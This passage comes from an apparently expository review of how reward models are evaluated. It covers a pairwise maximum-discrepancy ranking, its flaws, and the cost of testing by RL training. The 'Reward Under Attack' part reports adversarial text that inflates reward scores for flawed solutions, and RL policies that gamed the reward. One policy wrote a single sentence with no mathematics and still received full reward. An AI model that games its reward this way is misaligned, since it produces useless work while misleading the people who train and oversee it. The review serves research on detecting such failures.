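A test can also find its own difficult items. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, start with 1,000 prompts, reworded from public tests, and five answers to each from a pool of 20 language models. Ten reward models score all the answers. The researchers rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, and for every two reward models A and B they calculate the disagreement on each pair of answers:

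|(A's score for answer 1 − A's score for answer 2) − (B's score for answer 1 − B's score for answer 2)|

If reward model A scores two answers 0.9 and 0.2 and reward model B scores them 0.3 and 0.8, their disagreement is the difference between their score gaps, |0.7 − (−0.5)| = 1.2. For each of the 45 combinations of reward models, Claude Sonnet 4 judges the ten answer pairs with the largest disagreement. This takes 450 judgments, whereas labeling every pair would take 10,000. A Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking.

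The ranking looks very different from RewardBench 2's. Seven of the ten models also appear among the RewardBench 2 results that Malik and colleagues list:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with the judge on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 91.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 74.8% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 44.1% |
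| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 37.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 26.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 24.9% |

The model with the highest RewardBench 2 score comes last. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well this model handles unfamiliar cases. The judge probably didn't cause the low ranking, because on 200 of the pairs it agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. The ranking also stayed stable over five runs with new prompts and answers.

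The rescaling is a more likely source of distortion. A model's highest and lowest scores set its scale, so a few extreme scores can squeeze the others together. If A's scores are spread out and B's are squeezed, the selected pairs will mostly be those where A scores the two answers furthest apart, however accurate B's ranking is. Luo and colleagues did not train policies with the reward models, so it is unclear whether their ranking or RewardBench 2's is the better guide to training.

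The agreement rates are also relative. When two reward models rank a pair in opposite ways, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the average rate must be close to 50%, and across the ten models it is 49.9%. A model with a rate of 25% therefore isn't necessarily wrong most of the time, nor is one with a rate of 92% necessarily reliable. The method is also unlikely to select a pair on which two reward models make the same mistake, because their disagreement is small. As more models join, the method also stops saving work, since 46 reward models would require 10,350 judgments, more than labeling everything once.

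### Errors that nobody listed

All these tests use answers written or collected before any optimization took place. *Reward Under Attack* shows what they can miss. It tested process reward models from the Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM families. Both did very well on a rewording test. Paraphrasing, lengthening or shortening a solution changed its score by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. They were less consistent at detecting corrupted reasoning. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score by an average of 0.78 for the Qwen model but only 0.15 for the Skywork model.

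The researchers then searched directly for short pieces of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The average score rose from 0.24 to 0.95 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, but only slightly for the 7-billion-parameter version. The Qwen model's score did not rise, so it appeared the most robust of the three.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition. With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one introductory sentence and no mathematics. This earned a high reward because the Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, and the sentence made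 no claims that could be wrong.

The researchers estimated how much of the gain under the Skywork reward model came from style. On new problems, training raised the policy's average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the reward to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on wording. The same kind of reward model had barely reacted when the researchers rephrased ordinary solutions. It was sensitive to particular wordings that are rare in ordinary solutions, and the policy had learned to use them during training.

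The experiment shows that the reward can rise almost to its maximum without any useful improvement. Accuracy was low partly because such a small policy could hardly solve the problems to begin with. The researchers report no comparison run that rewarded correct results, so it's unclear how much a better reward would have helped.

A larger fixed test would not necessarily help, because training can amplify flaws that are rare enough for the test to miss. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a policy's answers has a flaw that the reward model overrates. A benchmark with 2,000 answers from this policy has only an 18% chance of containing a flawed answer. Suppose also that the flawed answers score half a point higher than the rest, and that β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.05. The ideal policy multiplies their odds by exp(0.5/0.05), or about 22,000, and gives a flawed answer 69% of the time.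 If they score a full point higher, almost all of its answers are flawed. Training can reinforce a flawed answer only after sampling one, but a run that draws 60,000 answers will include about six even before they become more common.

### The cost of testing by optimization

*Reward Under Attack* recommends training a policy against a reward model as a test before anyone relies on it. Wang also suggests aligning one common policy with each reward model as a standard test that would be harder to game, but expects this to need a lot of resources. Scoring a reward model on RewardBench 2 takes several thousand runs of the model, while measuring γ for one policy took Kim and colleagues 512,000. Reinforcement learning takes even more computation, because the policy has to write new answers throughout training and the results vary from run to run. Shang and colleagues needed 156 training runs to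 compare 13 reward models on four policies, with three runs for each pairing.

Someone also has to judge the resulting answers at several stages of training, which is expensive for open-ended requests. A result for one policy may not hold for another, so a new policy can require a new test.

Small tests can still be useful. The Qwen run failed within 100 steps, using a small policy and one year's competition problems. A failure like this is a good reason to reject a reward model for that kind of training. A short run without a failure is much weaker evidence for accepting one, because a longer run or a more capable policy may expose an error that the short run did not.
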